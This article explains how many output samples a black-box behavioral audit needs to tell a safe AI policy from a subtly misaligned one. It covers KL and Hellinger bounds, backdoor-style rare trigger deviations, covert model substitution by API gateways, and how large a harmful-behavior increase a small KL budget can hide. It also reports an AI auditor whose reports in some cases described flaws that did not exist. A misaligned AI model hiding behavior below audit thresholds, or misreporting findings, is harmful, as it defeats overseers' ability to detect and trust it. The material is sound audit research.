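# How many samples a behavioral audit needs to detect a subtly misaligned policy

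## The audit as a statistical test

A behavioral audit examines an AI system through its outputs alone. The auditor, who may be a regulator, an outside evaluator or the developer's own safety team, submits inputs, reads the outputs and decides whether the system is fit for use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, meaning that evaluators can query a model but cannot inspect its weights or internal computations.

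A behavioral audit infers a language model's overall behavior from a sample of its outputs. The auditor cannot test every input, and the model often answers the same input differently on different occasions. If a model is grossly unsafe, a few dozen outputs will usually show it. A subtly misaligned model is harder to detect because it acts against its developers' intentions in some respects, but nearly all its outputs closely resemble those of a safe model. Determining how many outputs the auditor needs in that case is a problem in statistical hypothesis testing.

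### Samples and errors

A policy is a system that maps each input x to a probability distribution over outputs y. A language model is a policy whose inputs are prompts and whose outputs are texts. Before the audit, the auditor fixes an audit distribution μ over inputs, such as the uniform distribution over a file of 10,000 prompts. The auditor draws x from μ, the policy returns y, and the pair (x, y) is one audit sample. The auditor collects n independent samples, starting a new conversation for each one.

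The policy under audit is either the safe policy P0 or the unsafe policy P1. The same symbols serve for the data that each policy produces:

P0(x, y) = μ(x) · P0(y | x)  and  P1(x, y) = μ(x) · P1(y | x).

A test is any rule that turns n samples into a verdict, "pass" or "flag". Its false alarm rate α (type-I error) is the probability that it flags P0, and its miss rate β (type-II error) is the probability that it passes P1. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) defines sample complexity as the smallest n at which some test keeps both errors within chosen limits. Because this definition considers all possible tests, a lower bound on sample complexity applies to every audit procedure, whether an expert or another AI model reads the transcripts.

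Neither error rate means much without the other. An auditor who flags 5% of policies at random, without looking at any outputs, achieves α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. Without sampling, an auditor can achieve any pair of error rates that sums to 1 or more, so a passed audit is informative only when α + β is well below 1. If the auditor knows both P0 and P1 exactly, the best test computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under P1 divided by their probability under P0, and flags the policy when the ratio is high enough.

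### Three distances, on one coin

The sample complexity depends on how far apart P0 and P1 are, and the theory often uses three measures of this distance. Suppose the audit consists of one yes-or-no question, which the safe policy answers "yes" with probability 0.5 and the unsafe policy with probability 0.6.

The total variation distance τ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.1. With one sample, the smallest α + β that any test can achieve is 1 − τ, or 0.9, which is barely better than the 1 achieved by flagging at random.

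The KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) is the average log-likelihood ratio of P to Q on data drawn from P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the coin, D(P1‖P0) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201 nats. Reversing the order gives 0.0204, so the order hardly matters here, but in other cases it matters a great deal. Suppose a safe policy never answers "yes" and an unsafe one answers "yes" 1% of the time. Then D(P1‖P0) is infinite, because a single "yes" rules out the safe policy, while D(P0‖P1) is only about 0.0101, because each "no" is only weak evidence for the safe policy.

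The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))².

The squared Hellinger distance H² is symmetric and runs from 0 to 2. (Pensia and colleagues define it as half this value, so their figures are half the ones here.) Up to constant factors, it determines the required sample size when the auditor weights both errors equally. The coin gives H² ≈ 0.0101. Comparing the policy that answers "yes" once in a hundred times with the one that never does gives 0.0100, although the total variation distance is 0.01 for that pair and 0.1 for the coin. Two deviations can therefore be about equally easy to detect even when one changes the policy's behavior ten times as often as the other.

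Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence with total variation:

D(P‖Q) ≥ 2τ², or equivalently τ ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

For the coin, the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal, since 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. An upper limit on KL divergence therefore limits how much the probability of any event, including a harmful one, can change. But a small change in probabilities does not limit KL divergence, which is infinite for the once-in-a-hundred policy.

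### From one token to a whole audit

Real outputs are longer than a yes or a no, and real audits use many prompts. The KL divergence copes with both through its chain rule, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out in its standard form: to compare two joint distributions, compare the first variable, then add the average divergence of the second variable given the first. In an audit sample the first variable is the input. The auditor draws it from μ whichever policy is on the other end, so its contribution is zero, and what remains is

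D(P1‖P0) = average over x drawn from μ of D(P1(·|x) ‖ P0(·|x)).

The likelihood ratio gives the same result, because μ(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Researchers who measure the divergence between prompted language models already report this average over a set of prompts, according to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). The divergence depends on both the policies and the prompts, so changing the prompts changes it even when both policies stay the same.

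The chain rule applies again inside a single answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. For an answer of T tokens,

D(P1(·|x) ‖ P0(·|x)) = Σₜ E[ D(P1(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ P0(·|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)) ],

where t runs from 1 to T and the expectation E is over beginnings of answers that P1 writes. The proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) takes a few lines: the logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio splits into one term per token, and averaging over later tokens leaves each term untouched. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on making a language model's working memory smaller, draws the practical consequence. If the expected divergence per token stays above some positive level, the divergence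 of the whole answer grows at least in proportion to its length. A shift of 0.0001 nats per token, which nobody could notice in any one word, adds up over 200 tokens to 0.02 nats, about as much as the biased coin.

Collecting longer answers does not replace collecting more of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit for commercial gateways that resell access to language models and may secretly serve a cheaper one. The audit measures sample size in calls rather than tokens, because the tokens within an answer depend on each other while separate calls are independent. In principle a longer answer can only add information, but in the paper's experiments the requested length had no stable relationship with accuracy, because the test reduced each answer to a score instead of computing the full likelihood. Reducing answers in this way, whether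 to a toxicity score or to a judge's label of "harmful" or "harmless", can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

The divergences over n independent samples sum to n · D(P1‖P0). The KL divergence per audit sample, and an upper limit κ on it, can therefore measure how subtle an unsafe policy is.

### Diffuse and rare deviations

An unsafe policy can have the same average divergence κ from the safe one whether it deviates uniformly or rarely. It may diverge by κ on every input. A model that flatters its users slightly too much, whatever they ask, comes close to this. Or it may match the safe policy exactly except on a set of trigger inputs, which the auditor draws with probability ε, the trigger mass. If the divergence on those inputs is κ/ε, the average is again ε × κ/ε = κ. The standard example of such a rare deviation is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular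 phrase or situation sets off.

Suppose the diffuse policy raises the probability of an unwanted behavior from 0.5 to 0.6 on every input. The rare policy always shows the behavior on one input in 500, and the safe policy would show it on those same inputs about once in 23,600 times.

| | Diffuse deviation | Rare deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs affected | all | 1 in 500 |
| Average KL, D(P1‖P0) | 0.0201 nats | 0.0201 nats |
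| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0101 | 0.0040 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of one sample from P1 | +0.18 or −0.22 | 0, or +10.1 on a trigger input |

The two deviations give the same average evidence per sample, but that evidence is distributed differently. Under the diffuse deviation, each sample moves the likelihood ratio slightly up or down, so the auditor has to accumulate many small changes. Under the rare deviation, an average of 499 samples in 500 leave the ratio unchanged, and the other multiplies it by 23,600. An auditor who stops after 100 samples has an 82% chance of having seen no trace of the rare deviation. Detecting it requires waiting for a trigger input, and the waiting time depends much more on ε than on κ.

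The auditing literature describes both kinds under various names. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies the rare kind, using an unsafe model whose outputs are indistinguishable from a safe model's outside a trigger set. One example is a self-driving car that is tested on data with little snow but driven where it snows. The trigger mass depends on the audit distribution as well as the car. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "substitution", where a gateway swaps the model on every request, from "dilution", where it swaps the model on a fraction ε of requests.

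Under dilution, the gateway reroutes requests at random, so an auditor who keeps sending the same prompt will eventually reach the substitute. But repeating a prompt that doesn't activate a true trigger reveals nothing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) allows for both possibilities, with a routing rule that may depend on the prompt and on past interactions.

### What the auditor has to work with

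We have not yet specified what the auditor knows in advance or can observe. Published audits differ on four points, each of which changes the number of samples needed.

The auditor may or may not have a trusted reference policy. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator who certifies a model and later poses as a customer to check that the vendor still serves a model that behaves the same way. The regulator can compare new answers with the certified ones. The rank-based test assumes more access to the reference, which the auditor runs on their own machine and can sample without limit, while the suspect service charges for every call and returns one answer each time. An auditor without a reference has no P0 to compare against. A judge can still label outputs, but the auditor must then estimate how often the policy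 fails, which is hardest when failures are too rare to appear in the sample.

A model of the unsafe policy, P1, is harder to obtain. With both P0 and P1, the auditor can run the likelihood ratio test, and Stein's lemma gives the sample size. Without P1, the auditor must look for any departure from P0, including harmless ones, and decide how much difference to tolerate. Lacking P1 need not make detection much less likely. When Zhang and colleagues removed the actual substitute from their library of candidates, the average probability of detecting a 30% dilution with 80 queries fell only from 0.85 to 0.78. However, that result concerns swaps between whole models, which tend to differ in many ways at once, and a policy built to resemble the safe one gives the auditor fewer differences to detect.

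The number of samples an audit needs also depends on what each query returns. In black-box access the auditor sees only the output, while grey-box access may also return the output's probability (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators such probabilities so that they can estimate a model's tendencies directly instead of inferring them from repeated sampling. This greatly reduces the number of queries needed to detect a diffuse deviation, since an auditor who sees a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives 0.5 needs only one. It helps little with a rare deviation, because the probabilities also match away from the trigger. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) illustrates this with a family of M policies,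 each of which acts unusually on one branch of an environment and like all the others elsewhere. Even an auditor who receives the full distribution over actions at every query needs a number of queries proportional to M to identify the policy.

Srivastava distinguishes passive evaluators, which must accept inputs from a fixed distribution, from adaptive evaluators, which can choose each input based on earlier answers. Adaptive choice makes the samples dependent, but the chain rule still holds. Shihab and colleagues analyze a policy with one hidden trigger. In their analysis, the KL divergence between whole transcripts (taken from safe to unsafe) equals the divergence per query on the trigger times the expected number of queries on the trigger if the policy were safe. Choosing inputs helps only to the extent that it raises that expected number. This is the central issue in red-teaming, where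 people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model misbehave.

An auditor that chooses its own queries and sees numerical outputs can be very effective. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times by querying it with invented patients, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. These were small prediction models, not language models. They returned exact numbers, and even the narrowest group of patients with a planted error made up 6% of the training data. The auditor also over-reported. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described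 something that was not in the model.

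## Sample size when both policies are known

The auditor's task is easiest when both P0 and P1 are known exactly. A developer who deliberately trained a misaligned copy of a safe model would come close to this, because they could compute the probability of any output under either version. An auditor who knows less about the unsafe policy needs at least as many samples.

A small example shows how the results work in practice. A judge who makes no mistakes labels each output harmful or harmless. The safe policy produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and the unsafe policy 2% of the time, and the auditor sees only the labels. The two KL divergences are

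D(P0‖P1) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.0031 nats,

D(P1‖P0) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039 nats.

### The best possible test

The likelihood ratio test decides between two known distributions, P0 and P1. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio of P1 to P0 for the whole audit. The test flags the policy when Λ is above a threshold t, passes it when Λ is below t, and flags it with a fixed probability when Λ equals t. The auditor chooses t and this probability so that the false alarm rate is exactly α. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other test with a false alarm rate of at most α has a lower miss rate, a result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

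In the proof, the auditor chooses which possible data sets should lead to a flag. Flagging a data set adds its probability under P0 to the false alarm rate and its probability under P1 to the detection rate. The auditor therefore gets the highest detection rate for the allowed α by flagging the data sets with the highest ratio of P1 to P0 first, until the false alarm rate reaches α.

In the example, each harmful output multiplies Λ by 2 and each harmless one multiplies it by 98/99. Λ therefore depends only on the number of harmful outputs, so the best test flags the policy when that number reaches a threshold, and looking for clusters or other patterns among the labels cannot improve it.

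The lemma identifies the best test but doesn't give its error rates. For yes-or-no labels, the auditor can compute them from the binomial distribution. For whole texts, the computation is usually too large, so the auditor uses approximations and bounds instead.

### Stein's lemma

Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein, describes how fast the miss rate can fall when the false alarm rate stays fixed. If βₙ is the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with n samples and a false alarm rate of at most α, then as n grows

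(1/n) ln(1/βₙ) → D(P0‖P1), or loosely βₙ ≈ exp(−n · D(P0‖P1)).

*Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) proves this using the law of large numbers. The logarithm of Λ is a sum of n independent terms, one per sample. If the policy is safe, each term averages −D, where D = D(P0‖P1), so for large n the sum is almost certainly close to −nD. The test passes the policy whenever Λ ≤ exp(−n(D − γ)), where γ is a small positive margin. A safe policy will almost always meet this condition when n is large, so the false alarm rate falls below any fixed α. Every data set that passes is less probable under P1 than under P0 by a factor of at least exp(n(D − γ)). Adding up the probabilities of these data sets under P1 therefore gives a miss rate of at most exp(−n(D − γ)).

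No test can do much better. Any test with a false alarm rate of α must pass data sets whose total probability under P0 is at least 1 − α. For large n, nearly all of P0's probability lies on data sets where Λ is at least exp(−n(D + γ)). The miss rate, which is the total probability of the passing data sets under P1, is therefore at least about (1 − α) · exp(−n(D + γ)). Because α affects only the constant in front, even an auditor willing to flag 99.9% of safe policies could not make the miss rate fall at a faster exponential rate.

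The order of the two policies in the KL divergence depends on which error the auditor holds fixed:

- With the false alarm rate fixed, the miss rate falls as exp(−n · D(P0‖P1)).
- With the miss rate fixed, the false alarm rate falls as exp(−n · D(P1‖P0)).

The average is always over the policy whose error rate stays fixed. In the earlier example, the unsafe policy answers "yes" once in a hundred times and the safe one never does. The auditor can avoid false alarms by flagging only after a "yes", which is why D(P1‖P0) is infinite. The unsafe policy still goes undetected with probability 0.99ⁿ.

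Polyanskiy and Wu suggest using the lemma to estimate the sample size, as a rule of thumb, by dividing ln(1/β) by D(P0‖P1). For a 5% miss rate in the 1% against 2% example, this gives 2.996/0.00312, or about 960 samples. Holding the miss rate fixed and requiring a 5% false alarm rate gives about 765 instead. The rule therefore gives two different sample sizes for an auditor who wants both error rates at 5%, and both are too low.

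### Chernoff information

An auditor may want both error rates to shrink as the number of samples n grows. Polyanskiy and Wu describe the possible trade-offs with a family of intermediate policies Pλ, whose probabilities are proportional to P0^(1−λ) · P1^λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, Pλ moves from the safe policy to the unsafe one. For each λ there is a test whose false alarm rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n · D(Pλ‖P0)) and whose miss rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n · D(Pλ‖P1)). Making one rate fall faster makes the other fall more slowly. At λ = 0, the false alarm rate does not fall exponentially, and the miss rate falls at the rate in Stein's lemma.

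At one value of λ the two rates are equal. Their common value is the Chernoff information, after the statistician Herman Chernoff:

C(P0, P1) = −min ln Σ P0(y)^(1−λ) · P1(y)^λ,

where the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. In the example it is about 0.00087 nats, reached at λ ≈ 0.53. This is a little over a quarter of D(P0‖P1), so reducing both errors together takes much more data than reducing one of them.

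At λ ≈ 0.53, the intermediate policy Pλ gives harmful outputs 1.44% of the time. When the best test makes an error in a large audit, typically close to 1.44% of the sampled outputs are harmful, whichever policy produced them. By chance, a safe policy has produced just enough harmful outputs to exceed the test's threshold, or an unsafe policy has produced just few enough to fall below it.

Unlike Stein's approximation, Chernoff's argument gives a guarantee at every sample size. If the auditor flags whenever Λ ≥ 1, neither error rate exceeds exp(−n · C), so about 3,430 samples keep both below 5%. This is more than the auditor needs, because the actual error rates at that sample size are below 1%.

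### Why 960 samples are not enough

The sample size for the example can be computed more directly. With n samples, the safe policy produces 0.01n harmful outputs on average and the unsafe policy 0.02n. The threshold must lie far enough above the first average to prevent false alarms and far enough below the second to prevent misses. For 5% errors, "far enough" is about 1.645 standard deviations on each side. For harm rates p0 and p1 that differ by δ, this gives

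n = 1.645² · [√(p0(1 − p0)) + √(p1(1 − p1))]² / δ².

The formula, which treats counts as normally distributed, gives about 1,550 samples to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful outputs from a 2% rate. An exact calculation with whole numbers of harmful outputs gives about 1,570 samples, with the policy flagged if 23 or more outputs are harmful.

With 960 samples, the safe policy produces 9.6 harmful outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The unsafe policy produces 19.2, with a standard deviation of 4.3. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor has to flag a policy only when it produces 16 or more harmful outputs. The false alarm rate is then 3.5%, but the miss rate is 20%, four times the rate Stein's approximation predicts.

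The approximation fails because it leaves out random variation. Its proof places the threshold very close to the average result for a safe policy, which is harmless only if n is large enough to make the variation around that average negligible. Volker Strassen worked out the next terms, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, restate with explicit constants. In audit terms,

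ln βₙ = −n · D(P0‖P1) + z · σ · √n − ½ ln n + a bounded remainder.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood ratio of one sample from the safe policy, about 0.070 in the example, and z is 1.645 when α is 5%. At 960 samples, the first three terms are −3.0, +3.6 and −3.4. The correction for random variation is larger than the main term, so the main term alone gives a poor estimate of the miss rate.

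The first term grows with n and the second only with √n, so for a given pair of policies, the first dominates as n increases. But when the auditor needs more samples because the policies are more alike, neither term changes much. For two nearly identical policies, an audit with both errors at 5% takes about 1.8 times as many samples as Stein's approximation suggests, however small the difference. The ratio approaches 1 only as the auditor lowers the allowed miss rate while keeping the false alarm rate fixed, and even then slowly. Polyanskiy and Wu illustrate their rule of thumb with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Even at those error rates, nearly identical policies require 46% more samples than the rule suggests.

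Lungu and Kontoyiannis show how inaccurate approximations of the miss rate can be in a small test. They use 50 samples to compare a distribution that gives "yes" 60% of the time with one that does so 25% of the time. When the false alarm rate is at most 1.6%, the lowest possible miss rate is about 0.1%, but Stein's approximation gives about one in a million. When the false alarm rate is at most 0.006%, the lowest possible miss rate is 9.8%. Stein's approximation still gives one in a million, and Strassen's version gives 84, which is impossible for a probability. An approximation designed for cases where both errors are small, with its own correction for sample size, is much closer, giving 0.2% in the first case and 8.3% in the second.

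Asymptotic results describe the limit as n goes to infinity and, as Pensia and colleagues emphasize, offer no guarantee at any particular n. Lungu and Kontoyiannis give a rigorous upper bound on the miss rate with explicit constants, but it applies only above a minimum sample size that depends on α and on how skewed the log-likelihood ratio is. For the 1% against 2% example with α at 5%, that minimum is about 9,700 samples, six times what the audit needs.

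### Hellinger bounds at any sample size

The squared Hellinger distance H² provides simpler guarantees because of how it behaves over many samples. Define the overlap of two distributions as Σ √(P0(y) · P1(y)), which equals 1 − H²/2. For independent samples the overlaps multiply, so the overlap of two whole audits is

A = (1 − H²/2)ⁿ.

The smallest achievable α + β is the sum, over all possible data sets, of the smaller of their two probabilities. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so this sum is at most A. A similar argument gives a lower limit, and together, at every n,

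1 − √(1 − A²) ≤ smallest α + β ≤ A.

In the example, H² is about 0.00174. To keep α + β at or below 10%, any test needs at least 954 samples by the lower limit, and 2,644 are enough by the upper limit. The auditor can calculate both numbers without knowing how the log-likelihood ratio varies.

| Calculation for 1% against 2% harmful outputs | Samples |
|---|---|
| Stein's approximation, miss rate fixed | 765 |
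| Hellinger lower bound, α + β ≤ 10% | 954 |
| Stein's approximation, false alarm rate fixed | 960 |
| Normal approximation, both errors 5% | 1,550 |
| Exact test, both errors 5% | 1,570 |
| Hellinger upper bound, α + β ≤ 10% | 2,644 |
| Chernoff bound, both errors at most 5% | 3,430 |

These bounds lead to a rule for an auditor who considers the two policies equally likely before the audit. Let η be the average probability of a wrong verdict, weighted by the prior probabilities of the two policies. The required sample size is then proportional to

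ln(1/η) / H²,

up to a constant factor that does not depend on the policies. The rule holds when η is at most 1/8 and the policies are not too far apart. For η = 5% it gives about 1,720 samples in the example, close to the true figure.

### Unequal priors and unequal errors

An auditor rarely thinks that a policy is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Suppose the less likely possibility has prior probability π. The auditor can choose the more likely one without collecting any data and be wrong with probability π, so an audit is useful only if η is below π. Pensia and colleagues show that the prior can make a large difference at realistic sample sizes, although it makes none under the asymptotic theory, where the average error falls at the rate C for every prior.

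Their example compares a distribution that never gives a certain result with one that gives it with probability ε. In an audit, the safe policy never produces a harmful output, and the unsafe policy produces one on average once every 1/ε samples. Suppose the auditor wants an average error of π/10, a tenth of the error from guessing.

If the unsafe policy is the less likely of the two, the auditor passes the audited policy unless it produces a harmful output. The only possible error is passing an unsafe policy that produced no harmful outputs, which has probability π(1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability falls to π/10 after ln(10)/ε, or about 2.3/ε, samples, regardless of the prior π.

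If the safe policy is the improbable one, the auditor starts out expecting to flag. A single harmful output confirms this, but a clean record has to overcome the prior before the auditor can pass anything. The required number of samples is about ln(10(1 − π)/π)/ε, which grows in proportion to ln(1/π)/ε as π shrinks. (Pensia and colleagues write α for this prior, which is not the false alarm rate.)

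With ε = 1/500 and π = 1%, the first case takes about 1,150 samples and the second about 3,450. In the second case, the first 2,300 samples cannot lower the average error, because even if every output is harmless, the policy is still more likely to be unsafe than safe and the auditor should flag it. The log(1/η)/H² rule does not distinguish the two cases, because H² is the same whichever policy is improbable.

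For general pairs of policies, Pensia and colleagues find three regimes, depending on how far η is below π.

- **η between π/100 and π/4.** The sample size is proportional to π ln(1/π) divided by the mutual information between one sample and the identity of the policy. Roughly, the auditor starts with a certain amount of uncertainty about which policy is present, and each sample removes some of it.
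- **η between π² and π/100.** The sample size is ln(π/η) times that of an easier audit with a less extreme prior and a modest error target. The auditor can reach the lower error by repeating the easier audit and taking the majority verdict, and no method does better by more than a constant factor.
- **η below π².** The sample size is again proportional to ln(1/η)/H². The auditor needs so much evidence that the prior hardly matters.

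The same results apply to an auditor who has no prior but limits the false alarm rate to α and the miss rate to β. The auditor can weight the safe policy by β/(α + β) and the unsafe policy by α/(α + β), then require a weighted average error of at most αβ/(α + β). Any test that meets this requirement also meets both limits. Setting a very low α is therefore mathematically similar to believing that unsafe policies are rare.

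Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replace the three regimes with one formula, which holds whenever η is at most π/16. Let P be the improbable policy and Q the other one, and define

a = ln(π/η), b = ln((1 − π)/η), λ = b/(a + b), m = 2ab/(a + b).

The number m is the harmonic mean of a and b. Up to rounding, the required sample size is at most

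m / ln(1 / Σ P(y)^λ · Q(y)^(1−λ)),

and at least a quarter of that. A range this narrow is useful for planning, whereas the earlier result left its constants unspecified. In the example with no harmful outputs under the safe policy, the two limits are exactly half and twice the true answer, whichever policy is improbable.

If the safe policy produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and the unsafe policy 2%, with π = 1% and η = π/16, the formula gives between 1,380 and 5,530 samples when the unsafe policy is the improbable one. When the safe policy is improbable, the range is 1,530 to 6,120. Which policy is improbable matters little here because no single output can rule out either one.

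Kazemi and colleagues also bound how many more samples an audit needs when each sample is reduced to a short label, as when a judge labels a long answer. If the auditor knows both policies and designs the best possible two-valued label, the number of samples increases by a factor that is at most logarithmic in the original sample size. The best such labels sort outputs by their likelihood ratio. This guarantee does not extend to a label of "harmful" or "harmless", since the unsafe policy may differ from the safe one mostly in ways unrelated to harm. Changing the labeling rule during the audit in response to earlier labels reduces the number of samples by at most about a factor of four compared with one well-chosen rule.

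These results all concern audits whose length is fixed in advance. An auditor who checks the evidence after each sample can often stop earlier.

### How sample size grows as the difference shrinks

When the two harm rates p0 and p1 = p0 + δ are close together, both KL divergences are approximately δ²/(2p0(1 − p0)), and H² is about half of this. The sample size is therefore proportional to 1/δ², so halving δ requires about four times as many samples.

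| Harm rate, safe policy | Harm rate, unsafe policy | Stein's approximation, 5% miss rate | Normal approximation, both errors 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 960 | 1,550 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3,130 | 5,290 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 63,200 | 112,400 |
| 1% | 1.01% | 6.0 million | 10.8 million |

The first step down in the table multiplies the sample size by 3.4 rather than the 4 given by the 1/δ² rule, because the unsafe policy's count varies more than the safe policy's when its harm rate is 2%. The rule is nearly exact for smaller differences. With 10,000 samples, an auditor can tell a 1% harm rate from one of about 1.35%. Using a million samples lowers the second figure only to about 1.03%.

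The required sample size depends on the safe policy's harm rate as well as on the difference between the two policies' rates. Suppose the unsafe policy produces harmful outputs one percentage point more often than the safe one, and the auditor again wants both errors to be at most 5%. If the safe policy never produces harmful outputs, about 300 samples are enough, because a single harmful output shows that the policy is the unsafe one. If the safe policy's rate is 1%, the audit needs about 1,550 samples. If the safe policy shows the audited behavior half the time, as it might with agreeing with a user's opinion, the audit needs about 27,000.

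The 1/δ² rule also stops applying when the safe policy's rate is zero. The sample size is then proportional to 1/δ, so halving the difference only doubles it. An auditor can sometimes shorten the audit by defining harm so narrowly that a safe policy would almost never meet the definition. The narrower definition also catches fewer of the unsafe policy's outputs, so it helps only if the safe policy's rate falls much more than the unsafe policy's. If it lowers the rates from 1% and 2% to zero and 0.5%, the audit shrinks from about 1,550 samples to about 600. If it instead lowers the unsafe policy's rate to 0.1%, the audit grows to about 3,000.

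## How much harm a small KL difference can hide

An auditor often cannot write down the unsafe policy but may know roughly how far it can have moved from the safe one. Suppose a developer trained the policy P1 from a safe starting point P0 and kept D(P1‖P0) at or below a KL budget of κ nats per audit sample. This budget limits both how often the policy can do something harmful and how soon an auditor can detect the change.

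### The largest possible rise

Let p0 be the probability that one sample from the safe policy contains a particular harmful act, such as leaking a password, and let p be the same probability for the unsafe policy. Both probabilities cover every text that commits the act, not one specific text. Now reduce each sample to a yes-or-no label for the act. By the data-processing inequality, discarding information never increases KL divergence, so the divergence between the labels is at most κ:

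kl(p‖p0) = p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p0)] ≤ κ.

Here kl(p‖p0) is the KL divergence between flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities p and p0. The highest rate the budget allows is the p above p0 that makes kl(p‖p0) equal to κ. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) uses the same step to show how many trials a gambler needs to find the best of several slot machines. A policy can reach the highest rate by raising the act's probability to p and keeping all other probabilities in proportion, which makes its divergence from P0 exactly κ.

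A budget of 0.01 nats is half the divergence between the fair coin and the 60% coin of the earlier example. It allows the following:

| Rate under the safe policy | Highest rate within 0.01 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 1.14-fold |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 8-fold |
| one in a million | 0.16% | 1,600-fold |
| one in a billion | 0.08% | 790,000-fold |

Over a million interactions, an act that would happen about once under the safe policy could happen almost 1,600 times. For rare acts, kl(p‖p0) is close to p · [ln(p/p0) − 1], so for a given p the divergence grows only with the logarithm of p/p0. Making the act a thousand times rarer under the safe policy, from one in a million to one in a billion, only halves the rate the budget allows.

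*Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) gives a bound that can be computed without solving an equation. With κ in nats, p is at most the larger of 2κ/ln(2/p0) and e√(2p0). For the one-in-a-billion act, this gives 0.093%, close to the true 0.079%. Pinsker's inequality is much looser for rare acts because it allows a rise of √(κ/2), or 7.1 percentage points, whatever the starting rate.

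A stronger guarantee would cap p at a fixed multiple of p0. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) derives such a cap from a limit on the largest log-likelihood ratio. It also derives a similar cap from a limit on KL divergence, but only if the ratio usually stays close to its average, and with an added allowance for the outputs where it does not. In the one-in-a-million example, those outputs are the harmful ones, so the allowance covers the entire rise in p.

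### When an audit could notice

The KL budget also gives a minimum sample size. The overlap A of two whole audits, introduced with the Hellinger bounds, is the average of √(P0/P1) over data from the unsafe policy. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so A is at least exp(−nκ/2). Putting this into the earlier lower limit on the two errors gives

smallest α + β ≥ 1 − √(1 − exp(−nκ)) ≥ ½ exp(−nκ).

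This is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on assessing the people who compare model outputs, uses the simpler form on the right. With κ = 0.01, any test needs at least 161 samples to bring α + β down to 0.1.

Pinsker's inequality gives almost the same answer, 162 samples. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Bretagnolle–Huber is sharper once the total divergence exceeds about 1.594 nats. The total for 161 samples is 1.61 nats. The difference matters for stricter audits. If α + β must be 0.01, the simpler Bretagnolle–Huber form requires at least 392 samples, while Pinsker's inequality requires only 197. Pinsker's inequality cannot require more than 200 samples at this budget, however small the errors, because it is vacuous at 2 nats or more, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out.

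An auditor who looks for the one-in-a-million act needs far more than 161 samples. If the policy commits this act 0.16% of the time, 161 samples contain no harmful act 78% of the time. With a perfect judge, the best test flags the policy at the first harmful act and needs about 1,900 samples to bring the miss rate down to 5%. The looser target of α + β = 0.1 requires about 1,470.

The gap comes from the direction of the KL divergence. D(P1‖P0) is 0.01 because each harmful act contributes 7.4 nats of evidence. By Stein's lemma, the miss rate depends on the divergence in the other direction, D(P0‖P1), which is only about 0.0016 nats. Dividing ln 20 by that divergence gives about 1,910 samples. The approximation works well here because the safe policy's record hardly varies. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality also holds in both directions, and using 0.0016 instead of 0.01 rules out reliable detection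 below about 1,030 samples.

An auditor who knows only κ cannot assume that the larger figure applies, because some policies within the same budget are much easier to catch. Suppose the safe policy admits that it doesn't know the answer in 1% of samples and the unsafe policy never does. D(P1‖P0) is again 0.01 nats, but a single admission clears the policy, and about 230 samples bring α + β down to 0.1. The general minimum of 161 is therefore not far from what some audits achieve. Detecting a rare bad behavior that a policy has gained can take several times as many samples as detecting a common habit that it has lost.

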